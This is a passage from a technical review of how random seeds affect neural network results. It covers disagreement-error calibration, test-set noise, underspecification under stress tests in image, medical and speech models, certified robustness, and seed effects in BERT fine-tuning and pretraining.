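| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Data order | 33.5 | 30.2 |
| Training images | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |

When only the starting weights or the data order changed, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. This held across many variants of the ResNet, and also on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

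To see where the relationship comes from, suppose that one trains many networks and records the share pₖ that assign a given input to class k. Two networks picked at random both choose class k with probability pₖ², so

disagreement = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Suppose also that the correct label is k with the same frequency, pₖ. When the correct label is k, a randomly picked network misses it with probability 1 − pₖ, so

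expected error = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The correct label behaves like one more network's prediction, so a network is wrong as often as it disagrees with another network.

If 70% of networks predict "cat" and the other 30% predict "dog", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the correct label is "cat" 70% of the time, the expected error is also 0.42, by the same calculation.

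A photograph usually has just one correct label, so these frequencies make sense only for a group of inputs with the same vote shares. Take 100 photographs, each of which 70% of the networks call a cat. If 70 of them show cats and 30 show dogs, the networks' error is 30% on each cat and 70% on each dog, which averages to 42%. The equality holds for the group but not for any single photograph in it.

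Matching the vote shares to the label frequencies is a form of calibration. It applies to the networks' votes, whereas calibration for seed ensembles usually applies to their averaged probabilities. Jiang and colleagues proved that when this condition holds, disagreement equals error on average over training runs. The result also holds under a weaker condition, which requires the match only after pooling all classes.

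Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs on which networks disagree more often than they err, and many on which they disagree less often. The two kinds roughly cancel out, and calibration explains how they can. The finding contradicts a simpler explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal had considered, in which every input is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random. Disagreement would then equal error on each input.

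### Why test scores have to vary

Jordan used the same condition to argue that a spread in test scores is unavoidable. With two classes, two networks disagree on image i when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). This is twice the image's contribution to the first sum in the variance formula. If the true error doesn't vary between runs, the expected variance of the test error is therefore

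Var(test error) = D / 2n = error / 2n

where D is the average disagreement, and the second step assumes calibration. Suppose that a two-class training procedure produces networks with 90% accuracy and that the test set has 1,000 inputs. The scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.1/2,000), or 0.71 points, even if all the networks are equally good. The spread disappears only if the networks make no errors or the test set is infinitely large.

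In the conference version of the paper, Jordan (2024) tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. It explained 99.6% of the variation between tasks in the standard deviation of test error. The commonly used formula for the variance, error × (1 − error)/n, gives a standard deviation of 0.95 points in the example above, which is too high because the formula treats all inputs as equally hard. For more than two classes, Jordan proved only a lower limit. For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, that limit is 0.075 points, about half the observed spread.

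The same reasoning applies to Picard's networks. With ten classes, D/2n is an upper limit on the variance from test-set noise, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers. If Picard's longer runs disagreed about as often as they were wrong, as other CIFAR-10 networks do, that limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and he observed 0.20. The whole spread could therefore have come from the finite test set, with no seed intrinsically better than another.

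### Objections to the calibration premise

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argued that the equality follows almost immediately from the assumption of calibration. The quantity 1 − Σₖ pₖ², averaged over inputs, is the error implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, and the calibration premise assumes that those probabilities are accurate. The proof also applies to a single network with calibrated probabilities if one draws labels at random from them, as Jiang and colleagues also point out. The theorem is therefore not specific to seeds, and it doesn't explain why networks trained from different seeds should be calibrated as a group.

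In practice, one needs labels to check whether the votes are calibrated on a new data set, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly.

Kirsch and Gal then tested the premise with 25 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration as they gradually added images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened as disagreement rose, even on the CIFAR-10 test set, and was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes to CIFAR-10. The premise is therefore least reliable when the networks disagree more or the images come from a new source, which is when an estimate of error would be most valuable.

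Jiang's group added a caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of this criticism. They accept that labels are needed wherever there is no prior reason to expect calibration, but suggest that calibration can probably be assumed in-distribution. They also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why a single pair of networks is enough in practice, given that an ensemble of two is poorly calibrated. Kirsch and Gal accept that the empirical relationship is real. In their experiment, error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the calibration measures did not explain this.

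Even in-distribution, the disagreement rate doesn't always equal the error rate. For the ImageNet networks of Bhojanapalli's group, disagreement was 8.8 points below the error rate, so using it as an estimate would have understated the error by more than a third. Comparing networks with each other can't reveal mistakes they share. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed the calibration error of the networks' votes, so the calibration error of the ImageNet networks must have been at least 8.8 points.

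Disagreement can be useful for ranking models even when it is a poor estimate of their error. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examined this on two datasets unlike the training data, ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells). The votes were badly calibrated on both, and worse on RxRx1, yet the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. Calibration alone therefore can't explain why agreement is informative on these datasets.

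For language models, the evidence is less direct. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested whether agreement between lightly fine-tuned copies of large pretrained models could predict their accuracy on unfamiliar images and text. The predictions were reliable when the copies had different random starting weights in the new final layer, but not when they differed only in the order of the data or the subset used for training. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights may be too similar for their disagreement to show where they are wrong.

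*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of shared errors, though between different models rather than seeds. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong about 22% of the time, and gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Their overall agreement was even higher, so an estimate of their error based on their disagreement would have been almost zero.

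### What equal average accuracy leaves open

Jordan's result concerns average accuracy on inputs from the same source as the training data. Individual answers can still change with the seed. The spread of 0.145 points that independent errors predict implies that exactly one of two fully trained networks is right on about 420 of the 10,000 test images. For fine-tuned language models, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measures the variation in average score separately from how consistently the models answer each input.

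Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that networks are equally good in other respects. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* repeated Jordan's split-half test for certified robustness (provable resistance to small input changes), which varied widely between seeds. For ten MNIST networks, robustness on one set of 50 images had a correlation of at least 0.97 with robustness on another, so the same networks tended to be more robust on both. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, which could easily arise by chance with only ten networks.

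Some training procedures also produce real differences in accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Trying several seeds and keeping the one with the best validation score therefore makes sense for the larger model, because a good score carries over to new data.

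Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared the scores of recent language models trained from different seeds. If their errors were independent across questions, about 5% of pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Compared with this rate, significant differences were more common on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and less common on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text.

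Other results point to real differences between seeds in fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training seeds was roughly twice the usual sampling variance, error × (1 − error)/n, where n is the number of test questions. Independent errors would keep it at or below that value. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Three seeds of one training method solved 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% of the 500 mathematics questions in MATH-500. Choosing 500 questions at random would give each score a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so the run that scored 31.1% was clearly worse.

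Inputs from a different source are another exception, as Jordan recognised. Among 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated variance in true accuracy was at least six times larger on three collections of unfamiliar images than on ordinary test images. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* compared speech recognition error rates between groups of speakers with different accents, using recordings unlike the training data. Enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the confidence interval for the gap between groups nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, though it should have shrunk too if the spread had been test-set noise.

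## Networks with equal accuracy under stress tests

Test-set noise explains most of the spread in accuracy between seeds on familiar images, but there may still be real differences on unfamiliar ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained image classifiers, medical models and BERT language models with new seeds and compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the ordinary test set does not check. Models with almost equal test accuracy often had clearly different stress-test results, which the researchers attributed to underspecification.

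### Underspecification and structural failure

In the journal version of the paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors whose expected loss, on inputs from the same source as the training data, is close to the lowest possible value.

This does no harm as long as the members of F* behave alike wherever people use them. When they don't, a held-out test set can't help developers choose between them, because they all do well on it. The pipeline may then return a badly behaved predictor even though F* contains a good one. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language summary, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe this as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline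 enforces.

Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor on the training source is wrong for the intended use. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor for such photographs has to use the ink. Every well-trained network would then share the defect regardless of its seed and would do badly on unmarked skin.

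In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, by contrast, the animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a network can be accurate without relying on the ground. Retraining from different seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, because a structural failure lowers every network's stress-test score by a similar amount, while underspecification can make the scores vary.

Removing a structural shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data, because the shortcut is informative there. If the pipeline is merely underspecified, however, an extra requirement can rule out the bad predictors without lowering that accuracy.

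### An epidemic with two possible peaks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible, I are infected and R have recovered:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

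dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Early case numbers therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from them. If the rate is 0.2 per day, an infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7 and one of 20 days with β = 0.25 both fit the data. But they give very different forecasts. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD), which is 4.5% for the short period and 48% for the long one.

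The researchers generated their data from the model itself, so the model had exactly the right form. They fitted β and D by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. The starting value of D determined the forecast, and two fits that matched the early data equally well had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

The distribution of starting values also affected the range of forecasts. The spread between repeated runs therefore depends partly on a convention for choosing those values, and it need not match the range of answers consistent with the data. Epidemiologists address this problem by adding outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

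### A shift that harms one network and spares another

D'Amour's group also analysed a network with one hidden layer mathematically. Its first-layer weights W are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θ:

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

The correct answer f*(x) is a linear function of the input. If the hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

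The theory covers the limit in which the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. Almost every W then leads to the same expected squared error R on familiar inputs. To see how far two such networks differ, write h₁ and h₂ for their errors, f₁ − f* and f₂ − f*. The average squared difference between the networks is

E[(f₁ − f₂)²] = E[h₁²] + E[h₂²] − 2E[h₁h₂] = 2R − 2E[h₁h₂]

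This is 0 for identical networks and 2R for networks whose errors are unrelated. The calculated value is close to 2R over a wide range of network sizes. The researchers call the two functions nearly orthogonal, though strictly it is their errors that are nearly orthogonal, since both functions approximate the same target. Real image classifiers trained from different seeds share far more of their errors.

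Because the networks' errors are unrelated, the same change to the inputs can harm one network and spare another. Training on a finite dataset leaves each network slightly sensitive to input directions that don't affect the correct answer. Adding the same small vector along such a direction to every input shifts all of the network's predictions by a similar amount. A network with a different W is sensitive to different directions, so its predictions barely change. A vector chosen for one network roughly tripled that network's expected error, while the error of independently drawn networks barely changed. Simulations with 80 input dimensions matched the theory.

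The result proves that every such network has its own weakness, which its test error does not reveal. It doesn't show how often these weaknesses matter in practice, because the researchers needed to know W to construct the shift, and real changes such as a new camera or a new hospital are not designed to target one particular seed.

### The protocol

To test real networks, D'Amour and colleagues train a model several times, changing only the seed or some other minor detail, and confirm that the copies have nearly equal test scores. They then apply stress tests of three kinds. Some compare subgroups of the ordinary test set, some use inputs from a different source, and some alter individual inputs in ways that should not change the answer. Before attributing a spread in the results to underspecification, the researchers check three things:

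- its size, compared with the spread on the ordinary test set or between different network designs;
- whether test accuracy predicts the stress-test score, in which case the copies were not really equivalent;
- whether the copies differ systematically, and not just through randomly scattered errors.

A study of genetic risk scores illustrates the second check. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that they are almost interchangeable as inputs, so the researchers took one variant from each of 129 groups of such variants and used a different combination for each model. All the models learned from the same 82,309 British participants and did about equally well on other British participants. Their errors varied much more on 14,898 people of other ancestry, and the rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the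 two test groups was only 0.135. A linear model like these has a single best solution, so the variation came from the choice of variants and not from a random seed.

### Damaged and unusual photographs

The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images. All 30 copies shared the same pretrained weights, but the researchers used three schemes to initialize the new weights, with ten copies per scheme. Differences between the copies therefore reflect the scheme as well as the seed.

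One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage, such as blur or pixelation, to the ImageNet test pictures, and the results below are for the most severe level. The other, ObjectNet, is a crowdsourced collection of pictures of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
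|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones. Test-set noise can't explain this, because if errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation on 50,000 images could not exceed 0.22 points, whatever the accuracy. The spreads for pixelation, contrast and blur are several times that limit for both networks, while those for brightness are close to it.

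But the average drop in accuracy is much larger than the spread between seeds. Pixelation lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 56 points on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 2.4 points. Most of the failure is therefore common to all 50 networks, as one would expect from a structural problem. It could still be underspecification in a wider sense if another design or training method were equally accurate on ordinary images and more accurate on pixelated ones. D'Amour's group point out that changing seeds explores only a small part of F*.

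Ordinary test accuracy did not help identify the more robust networks. For every kind of damage tested, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between test accuracy and stress-test accuracy included zero. This is a weak check, however, because the differences in ImageNet accuracy between seeds are mostly noise and would correlate weakly with anything. If the real spread is 0.03 points, as Jordan estimates, and the observed spread is 0.11, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.3, which 50 networks are barely enough to detect. The result does show that choosing a seed by its ImageNet score is not an effective way to get a robust network.

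Disagreement also rose sharply on unfamiliar images. Pairs of ResNets gave different labels to 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. But the networks also made many more errors on ObjectNet, which makes more disagreement possible. The next table shows disagreement divided by the error rate and, separately, by the disagreement that independent errors would produce.

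| Network | Test images | Disagreement (%) | Divided by error rate | Divided by value for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 16.0 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 50.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| BiT | ImageNet | 6.4 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 25.3 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

For ResNet-50, raw disagreement more than triples, but normalised disagreement barely changes. For BiT, normalised disagreement rises by about a seventh. Disagreement relative to that expected from independent errors rises more, by roughly 40% for each network, but this is still much less than the raw increase. Most of the rise in disagreement therefore accompanies lower accuracy, and the raw figures alone are poor evidence that the networks have learned different things.

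Permutation tests, which give better evidence, compare the observed spread in accuracy with the spread expected if test-set errors were distributed among the networks at random. On ImageNet, the observed spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was larger than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). Some networks were therefore really better than others on ObjectNet, although the researchers treat these p-values as descriptive.

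The differences on ObjectNet are real but small. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 50 ResNets would typically score about half a point above average. Test accuracy also predicted accuracy on ObjectNet somewhat better than it predicted accuracy on damaged images, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71).

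Pixelation had a larger effect, which also appeared when the researchers averaged the networks' predictions. Averaging a few ResNets was enough to beat the best single one on ordinary images, but on pixelated images even averaging all 50 was not. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that it can be better to select a network that meets the requirements of the application than to average all the equally accurate ones. Selecting one requires a stress test that matches the application. Scores on different kinds of image damage were only weakly correlated, so the best network for one kind may not be the best for another.

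### Cameras, skin types and hospital records

Medical models are often used on data from new equipment or a different mix of patients. D'Amour's group fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used images from a fifth. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

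AUC varied more between the ten copies on 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers meant this significance test to rule out sample size as the explanation, but it only checks whether the two spreads differ. Test-set noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so noise alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as wide on the smaller set. A significant difference therefore doesn't show that the new camera was responsible.

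The predicted probabilities also suggest that the copies process the new images differently. The researchers show two copies that had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different ones on the fifth, though this is a single pair out of 45.

A second study accounted better for sample size. It compared the accuracy, on patients with different skin types, of ten copies of a network that recognises skin conditions. The copies differed more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, as they would on any small group. The researchers therefore shuffled the skin-type labels across the test images many times to see how much accuracy would vary by chance in groups of the same sizes.

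| Skin type (Fitzpatrick scale) | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise readily explains the variation for three of the four types. Type IV is the exception, but four independent tests have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or below even if all the variation is noise. The paper calls the results exploratory. D'Amour and Heller are less cautious in their summary, reporting that the seed caused variation in the skin-type subgroups without mentioning how much of it could be noise. They also note that both imaging studies used research models checked only on randomly held-out data, whereas medical reporting guidelines have long recommended validation on data from elsewhere.

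The third medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. Hospital staff take most routine blood samples in the early morning and extra samples from patients they are worried about, so the time of a test carries information about risk even without its result. To test how much the model relied on such clues, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

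In one version of this test, on early-morning samples, the changes cancelled 1,417 of one network's warnings and 1,560 of another's. The two networks differed only in their seeds, yet just 570 of the cancelled warnings were the same. These counts are small for a window with about 333,000 blood samples. Warnings near the decision threshold are easy to cancel, so the overlap may be low partly because the two networks had different patients near their thresholds.

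This example is also relevant to the claim that underspecification can be fixed without reducing accuracy. A network that the researchers trained without time stamps scored 0.368 on their measure of performance, slightly better than the others, which scored between 0.346 and 0.366. However, the time of day could still be predicted from the network's internal features with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records contain the same information.

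### Seed variation in comparisons of medical models

If retraining can change a model's score, a small advantage of one method over another may not survive a new seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated the consequences for medical imaging. For methods that outline organs or tumours, they started from the usual uncertainty about the difference between two average scores on n test cases and added a variance δ² for each method's seed:

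SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across cases, and r is the correlation between those scores. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, but the seed terms do not. With δ = 0.01 for both methods, SE cannot fall below 0.014, so a difference of less than about 0.023 would not be significant at the 5% level even with unlimited test data. In the simulations, researchers needed differences of more than 3 percentage points to be confident.

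The constant δ is the weak point of this argument. Sanchez and colleagues took it from earlier studies in which test sets had between 16 and 188 cases and standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. On sets that small, much of the spread between seeds could be test-set noise, which would shrink with more cases. They acknowledge that the effect on large test sets is uncertain and that their estimates may be too high there. A constant δ suits stress tests better because networks trained from different seeds really do differ in quality there.

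### Speech recognition for different groups of speakers

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* took an approach much like D'Amour's, using a recent speech recognition model and six seeds. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the recordings and dropout.

Word error rates on similar recordings fell within 0.04 percentage points of each other, but on Common Voice, a more varied collection, they spanned 8.57 points. The wider range could be partly because Common Voice is harder, as with the image classifiers, so the researchers divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. This gave 1.1% for easy recordings from the familiar source, 4.7% for difficult ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. Difficulty explains some of the increase, but the change of source seems to matter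 more. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern across three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

The study was mainly about fairness, which the researchers measured as the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups, divided by the overall error rate. They also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio, to compare its effect with that of the seed. With three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups (p = 0.009) and compression for 8.3%. However, compression accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

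A seed that makes the model worse overall can also widen the gaps between groups. After the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy, only 4% of the variance remained in the ratio of error rates between speakers with different accents, so this effect explains nearly all the variation in that measure. For the gap between ethnic groups, 81% remained, so the seed seems to have changed which speakers the model worked well for, and not only its overall accuracy.

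More varied training data may reduce the problem. When the researchers extended the training set to 960 hours by adding harder recordings, the seed mattered more than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. But extending it from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings had increased the spread between seeds by 37%, so more data alone isn't enough. Training for three epochs on the 460 hours didn't help either.

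### Certified robustness

The certified robustness described earlier depends on the size of the changes considered. Here it is the share of test images whose label provably stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* covers ten small ResNets trained on MNIST digits and ten trained to recognise frost in photographs of the Martian surface. The researchers ran a leading verification program on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation possible if the outcomes for different images were independent.

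| Data set | ε | Average certified (%) | Standard deviation across seeds | Limit for independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
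| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 |

On MNIST, the seeds clearly produced networks of different quality. On the Mars photographs, most of the spread could be due to the choice of 100 images, except at the largest ε. This may also be why a Mars network's robustness on one half of the images was such a poor predictor of its robustness on the other half.

The size of the MNIST figures depends on the ε at which robustness is measured. In this range, average certified robustness falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε, so small differences between networks produce large differences in score. A standard deviation of 28.9 points at ε = 0.007 corresponds to a difference of very roughly 0.001, or about 14%, in the change that a network can withstand. This difference is still real, but far less dramatic. The verification program also has a time limit, so a network can score badly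 because proofs about it take longer rather than because it can be fooled.

The researchers contrast this spread with a standard deviation of only 0.057 points in accuracy. But they stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% on the test set, which left accuracy hardly any room to vary. The networks may therefore have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect their robustness.

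They also compared their results with 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of 2 to 10 percentage points without confidence intervals. The researchers consider those gains unconvincing because they are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either data set. But they used ordinary training, whereas much of the work they surveyed used training designed to make networks provably robust, and such networks may vary less from seed to seed. Only new runs of those methods can show whether the published improvements would persist after retraining.

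## BERT models trained from different seeds

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Engineers train it in two stages, each with its own random seed. During pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles from the words on both sides. During fine-tuning, engineers add a small classifier to the pretrained network and train both on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The pretraining seed controls the network's initial weights and the order of the text. The fine-tuning seed controls the classifier's initial weights and the order of the labelled examples.

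Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) needed about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips for each pretraining run of a standard-sized BERT. Most researchers therefore download a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) and only fine-tune it. If they all use the same checkpoint, their results may hold for that network but not for BERT in general.

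### One hundred fine-tunings of one checkpoint

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

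The models also gave similar answers to individual pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526. On average, two models disagreed on 6.9% of pairs, a normalised disagreement of about 0.43, which is close to the figure for the pretrained BiT image classifiers. At this rate of disagreement, test-set noise alone could spread 100 scores over about 0.9 points, so real differences in accuracy can explain little of the observed 1.2-point range.

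The models differed much more on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts. In MNLI, the first sentence usually implies the second if the two share most of their words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. HANS includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the models' accuracy on five kinds of these pairs. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS treats "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer.

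| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive verb | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Across all five kinds of sentence, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If each kind counted equally, the standard deviation would be about 6 points if a model's accuracies on the different kinds were unrelated, and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. A model that avoids the shortcut on one kind of sentence therefore tends to avoid it on others, which suggests that the seed affects how much a model relies on shared words in general.

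However, none of the models had fully learned the grammar. Even the best was barely more accurate than chance overall, and all 100 failed on passives. Changing the seed affected how often the models relied on the shortcut, but their average accuracy of 28% reflects a shared weakness.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change can improve) and that training is equally likely to reach any of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reviews evidence that models that resist the shortcut lie in separate basins from models that follow it, which fits this idea. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also links inconsistency between runs to the training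 data, as well as to a preference for simple rules.

A researcher who fine-tuned BERT only once could have concluded either that it nearly always gets the swapped-noun examples wrong or that it usually gets them right. Relying on one run is common. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports that 24 of the 85 language-processing papers in Bethard's survey used a single fixed seed.

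### Gender associations and the pretraining seed

All of McCoy's models started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. To test the effect of pretraining, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, from five seeds. They then fine-tuned each network 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task.

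One task was pronoun resolution, in which a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", "she" is the mechanic, but a model might give that answer a lower probability than it would if the pronoun were "he", because most mechanics are men. The researchers measured this difference for many occupations and correlated it with the percentage of women in each, according to US labour statistics. A high correlation means that the model's preferences follow those statistics, though it doesn't show how large the preferences are.

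Accuracy on the ordinary pronoun test ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the gender correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models were not clearly more or less stereotyped. For pronouns, the rank correlation between accuracy and gender correlation was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.28). The stereotype is therefore not necessary for accuracy, as one would expect if the training procedure is underspecified.

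To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour's group grouped the 100 models by pretraining run and calculated an F statistic:

F = 20 × (variance of the five group averages) / (average variance within a group)

Even if the pretraining seed had no effect, the group averages would differ slightly by chance. An average of 20 runs has one twentieth of the variance of a single run, so multiplying by 20 makes F about 1 in that case. F for gender correlation in pronoun resolution was 7.91, so some pretraining seeds led to consistently stronger gender associations than others.

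The factor of 20 magnifies the effect of pretraining on F, so F can be large even when pretraining doesn't cause most of the variation. The share of variance that comes from the pretraining seed is approximately (F − 1)/(F + 19), as shown in the last column of this table.

| Measure | F | Share from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun resolution, gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |
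| Sentence similarity, task score | 5.66 | 19% |
| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 1.71 | 3% |
| MNLI with spelling errors added | 25.11 | 55% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 17% |

These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. Under the usual assumptions, the 26% for pronouns could be anywhere from about 8% to 76%, and the researchers doubt those assumptions hold. The data show that pretraining can leave lasting differences, but they don't establish how large its share is.

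The five networks also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, which tests whether a language model prefers stereotyped completions of a text, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, although they differed in size, design and training data.

### Twenty-five pretraining runs

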